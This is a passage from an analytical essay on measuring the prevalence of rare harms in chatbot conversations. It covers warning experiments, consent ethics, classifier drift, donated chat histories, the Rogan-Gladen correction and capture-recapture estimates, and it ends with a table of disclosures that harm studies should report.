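A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by showing different notices to randomly chosen users. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports such an experiment on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat service. From February to June 2022, software looked for players whose behaviour suggested a high risk of committing or suffering violations related to sexual grooming. Half of all players were eligible for warnings, and the high-risk players among them received a message saying that their usage resembled that of people who had been in trouble and reminding them of the rules.

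Among women, detected violations were 22% lower in the warned group during the first two weeks, and the effect lasted for about 12 weeks. Among men, the difference was 11% in the first two weeks and not statistically significant. The warnings had no detectable effect on how many days people used the service, so people leaving probably doesn't explain the result.

Concealment might explain the fall in recorded violations, since the service's own moderators supplied the count. Takano and colleagues acknowledge that predators can evade moderators, and suggest using reports from players as well. However, warned women also chatted less at night, when violations are most common. That measure doesn't depend on moderators detecting anything, so at least some of these women had changed their behavior.

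Warnings can also send people elsewhere. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews research on crime prevention, describes a trial in which 43% of people who saw a warning tried to enter a website called Swap My Babe, compared with 60% of those who saw none. Counting clicks on one site can't show how many of the people who saw a warning and stayed out went to a different one.

Detecting a change in a rare harm requires a very large experiment. If the measured rate were 0.9%, a company would need about 165,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative fall. If the rate were 0.1%, it would need about 1.5 million in each group. OpenAI has enough users for this, but an outside researcher would need its help.

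The ethical limits are harder to overcome. Asking for specific consent would tell people about the experiment and might change their behaviour. *Mental States* describes an experiment that showed two new scam warnings to nearly 200,000 users of the Chinese payment service Alipay without asking for additional consent. Pigg Party relied on its existing terms and a notice that it monitors conversations. Both experiments were meant to protect people from harm, which makes the lack of specific consent easier to defend than in an experiment designed only to improve statistics.

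Lying to users about whether their conversations are kept would be worse. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), researchers told some participants that a chatbot would not retain their conversations, but logged everything they typed. If a company did this, someone might reveal a crime or a plan for suicide because of a false promise, and the company would then have to decide whether to act on what they revealed.

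A company can therefore test only true notices, for example by comparing a prominent one with a brief one. This measures the effect of the reminder, but not of any fear that both groups already felt. Even a true notice could frighten someone out of asking for help, so an independent committee should approve the wording and be able to stop the experiment.

### Banned accounts and old classifiers

Distortions that come from the company's own procedures are easier to fix. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) finds that account suspensions are the main cause of bias from posts that disappear from Twitter datasets. A chatbot company could prevent similar losses by counting each month's conversations before it removes banned accounts, and keeping the totals after it deletes the text. In the earlier example, where reviewers banned 8,000 fraudsters, the researcher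 would then have the original rate of 0.90% instead of 0.10%.

Researchers can use totals to answer only the questions they thought to ask beforehand. If they learned of a new kind of fraud a year later, they couldn't go back and count it. The totals also can't show what banned users did next.

The company could keep an old classifier running beside the new one to separate changes in behaviour from changes in software. In the earlier example where a better classifier made fraud seem to rise by 6%, the old one would have shown a fall of 9%, close to the true fall of 10%. When Pinterest updates the risk scores it uses for sampling, Dobi and colleagues run the old and new versions together and check that the estimates agree. They also relabel past data when policies change.

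An old classifier gets worse as language changes and as users learn which wording gets them banned. If a newer one finds a growing number of cases that the old one misses, users may be disguising their requests, although innocent changes in language could have the same effect. Comparing the two classifiers can't reveal disguised requests that both miss.

### Surveys and donated histories

Researchers can sometimes study conversations without a company's permission. ChatGPT users can download their histories and give them to researchers, and European data-protection law gives people a right to such copies. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their histories and answered a survey. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, some going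 back to December 2022. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same group to study the safety of the chatbot's answers.

Each donated history covers one person over time, so outsiders could use the donations for their own event studies. They could also ask donors for histories from every chatbot they use, which would show whether someone had taken a sensitive subject to another company's chatbot.

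A survey of the same people could measure concealment. Researchers could ask donors about suicidal thoughts, then check how many of those who reported such thoughts had mentioned them to a chatbot. They could use an indirect method such as randomised response, but because it hides individual answers, they could then make this comparison only for groups. Some people may never have wanted to discuss the subject with a chatbot, so silence alone wouldn't prove that they were afraid.

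Donors are a select group, though. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible participants completed an initial study and donated their ChatGPT histories. Researchers obtained 425 of those histories for the follow-up, covering 15% of the eligible participants. All of them were experienced survey participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Donors also choose what to hand over, and conversations they have deleted are unlikely to be in the download.

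*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after being given the chance to remove sensitive passages. People who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely to. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results. The correction relies on assumptions about unobserved reasons for donating. For example, someone who refuses because of a single frightening conversation may be the same age as a donor and use the service in the same way.

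Donations are therefore more useful for studying users at risk than for studying fraud. A person with suicidal thoughts might agree to help researchers, but a scammer has no reason to hand over evidence.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know how often a classifier makes mistakes, they can correct the measured rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard method for medical tests. In the notation used earlier, and assuming that nobody leaves the sample:

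p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

The top of the fraction subtracts the false flags, and the bottom scales up the rest to account for missed cases. In the fraud example, the measured rate before the announcement was 0.899%, sensitivity was 0.8 and the false-positive rate was 0.001. The formula gives (0.00899 − 0.001) ÷ 0.799, or 1%, which is the true rate.

After the announcement, the measured rate was 0.486%. A researcher who still assumed a sensitivity of 0.8 would correct this to 0.48%. The correction would make the trend less accurate, because the corrected figures would show fraud falling by 52% and the uncorrected figures by 46%, when it had really fallen by 10%.

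With the true new sensitivity of 0.6, the formula gives 0.64%, the actual share of fraud among the remaining conversations. This figure still excludes fraudsters who have moved to other services.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when researchers measure an AI grader's accuracy on one model's answers and reuse the result to correct its grades for another's. In a simulation with a weak grader that judged one model much more accurately than the other, this correction made the comparison between them less accurate. On a real set of biology questions, it ranked the worse model above the better one. The error grows as the difference between the grader's sensitivity and its false-positive rate shrinks, so Fiedler recommends reporting that difference separately for each model. A harm study should report it separately for the periods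 before and after a change in enforcement.

Dobi and colleagues measure their labelling model's accuracy on current samples, drawn in the same way as the data they are correcting. Public conversations are a poor substitute for such samples. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat, a public dataset, but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. *Catching One in Five* warns against mixing units by applying sensitivity measured for whole patterns of behaviour to a rate for individual messages.

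Reviewing fresh samples takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If 0.64% of conversations involve fraud, people would have to read 10,000 random ones to find about 64 cases, and the margin of error on a sensitivity of 0.6 would be about plus or minus 0.12. Pinterest reduces the work by sampling content with high risk scores more often, which made violations 6 to 11 times more common in its samples, and then adjusting for the oversampling. This helps less with harmful conversations that are well disguised, because their scores are low.

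*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies the correction to a rare subject, pregnancy in police reports of road crashes. It uses only a preselected group of reports, most of them relevant, because across all the reports even a tiny false-positive rate would overwhelm the real cases. A harm study that preselected in this way would probably leave out the people trying hardest to hide.

Human reviewers may not solve the problem either. In the fraud example, a quarter of the remaining fraudsters disguised their requests perfectly. If the reviewers were fooled as well, they would find 4,725 fraudulent conversations instead of 6,300. The classifier catches 3,780 of them, so the researchers would conclude that its sensitivity was still 0.8. Rechecking the classifier's accuracy would therefore leave the corrected estimate at 0.48%.

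Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, note that every such correction assumes something stays constant. Some methods assume that harmful conversations keep getting the same range of scores, while others assume that a given score always means the same probability of harm. Concealment breaks both assumptions, because it lowers the scores of harmful conversations and so makes a low-scoring conversation more likely to be harmful. A wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is better. In Wu and Resnick's simulations, choosing the wrong assumption with a weak classifier gave an estimate of 98% when the true prevalence was 33%. With a strong classifier, the estimate was 63% when the true prevalence was 60%.

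### How far prevalence could be from the estimate

Researchers who can't measure concealment and exit can still work out how much they might matter. Let k = a ÷ b, the share of harmful users who stay in the sample divided by the share of other users who stay. Rearranging the measured-rate formula gives:

p = (m − f) ÷ [k × (s − m) + m − f]

If k is 1, both groups leave at the same rate and this becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula. If k is 0.5, harmful users are half as likely to stay as everyone else.

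Suppose researchers know that the measured rate is 0.486% and the false-positive rate is 0.001, but only that sensitivity is between 0.4 and 0.8 and k is between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the prevalence for different combinations of sensitivity and k.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8 | 0.48% | 0.64% | 0.96% |
| s = 0.6 | 0.64% | 0.86% | 1.28% |
| s = 0.4 | 0.97% | 1.29% | 1.92% |

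Fraud began at 1%, so it could have halved or nearly doubled. More conversations would make the measured rate more precise but would not narrow this range.

Learning either sensitivity or k would more than halve the width of the range. If researchers knew that sensitivity was 0.6, prevalence would be between 0.64% and 1.28%. If they knew that k was 0.71, as in the worked example, prevalence would be between 0.68% and 1.35%. In both cases, they still couldn't tell whether fraud rose or fell.

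The most useful single measurement would cover both problems together, because when harm is rare, the prevalence estimate depends mainly on k multiplied by s. Suppose researchers had an independent list of 400 people who were using chatbots for fraud, and the study flagged 42% of them, counting those who had left as missed. If 98% of other users had stayed, prevalence would be between about 0.81% and 1.02%, allowing for sampling error. That range would rule out prevalence having halved or doubled, but not its having stayed the same.

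Such a list would be hard to get. Police could identify some fraudsters from seized computers, but people who get arrested may hide their chatbot use less carefully than those who avoid arrest. A clinic could ask patients with known suicidal thoughts to share their conversations from every chatbot they use. Patients who agreed might be more open than those who refused, but researchers would at least know about the suicidal thoughts even when the chats didn't mention them.

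### Capture-recapture

Researchers can also estimate a hidden population from incomplete lists. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a later catch. Health researchers compare lists of drug users in a similar way, because, as *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains, surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups. With two lists:

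estimated population = (people on list 1 × people on list 2) ÷ people on both

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for fraud and the company identifies 200 of them in March. If it identifies 20% of the 1,000 in June, and those it caught in March are as likely to be caught as the others, the second list will have 200 names and 40 will be on both. The estimated total number of fraudsters is 200 × 200 ÷ 40, or 1,000.

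This works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. People who have received a warning may become more careful. If the company catches only 10% of the 200 people on the March list in June, but 20% of the other 800, the June list will have 20 + 160 = 180 names. The estimate becomes 200 × 180 ÷ 20, or 1,800, which makes fraud appear nearly twice as common as it is because people hid better after being warned. If the company bans everyone on the March list and none of them returns, no names overlap and the formula gives no answer.

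*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* considers whether this kind of wariness made its estimates higher than the accepted figure of 1,500 to 2,000. Estimates can also be too low when people on one list are more likely to appear on another, which *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes is often true of health lists. If a company watched the people on its March list closely and caught 40% of them in June, the estimate would fall to 600.

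A third list lets researchers model some of these connections. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* used three lists, which allowed eight models, each with different assumptions about which lists were connected. Several models may fit the data about equally well but give different totals, so researchers need outside evidence to choose between them.

Using lists from two chatbot companies would avoid the problem of banned users disappearing from the second list. But the companies would have to match people across their services, which would create a new privacy risk and give users another reason to hide. Fraudsters who only use models on their own computers would be on neither list.

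### What a harm study should disclose

Readers can't judge the bias in a published rate without knowing how the researchers produced it and what users were hearing about enforcement at the time. A harm study should disclose at least the following.

| Disclosure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Shares of users and conversations missing because of bans, deletions, opt-outs and age limits | The missing conversations may contain much of the harm |
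| Sensitivity and false-positive rate, with dates, samples and margins of error | An old correction may no longer be valid |
| Results from the old and new classifiers on the same conversations | A change in software can look like a change in harm |
| Dates of publicised enforcement and of changes in what the chatbot refuses | Users may have changed their behaviour partway through |
| Numbers of people and conversations, as well as rates | A rate can fall because other use has grown |
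| Prevalence under several values of s and k | One corrected figure can hide a wide range |
| Any sharing of results with enforcement staff | Users may have had reason to fear the study itself |

Misuse and harm to users need separate figures, since the bias may run in different directions.

Anthropic already discloses some of this. In its appendix, it lists the months and subscription plans it sampled and reports that the categories it altered or withheld covered between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations reviewed in each study. OpenAI publishes some information about users' exposure to the authorities, including the 146 government requests for content it received in the first half of 2026. Neither company has published a range of prevalence estimates that allows for users who conceal harmful use or leave the service.

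Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, because criminals could use separate accuracy figures for each kind of misuse to learn which requests are least likely to be caught. A company could publish accuracy for broad categories after a delay, and give the full figures to an outside auditor who can check its calculations.
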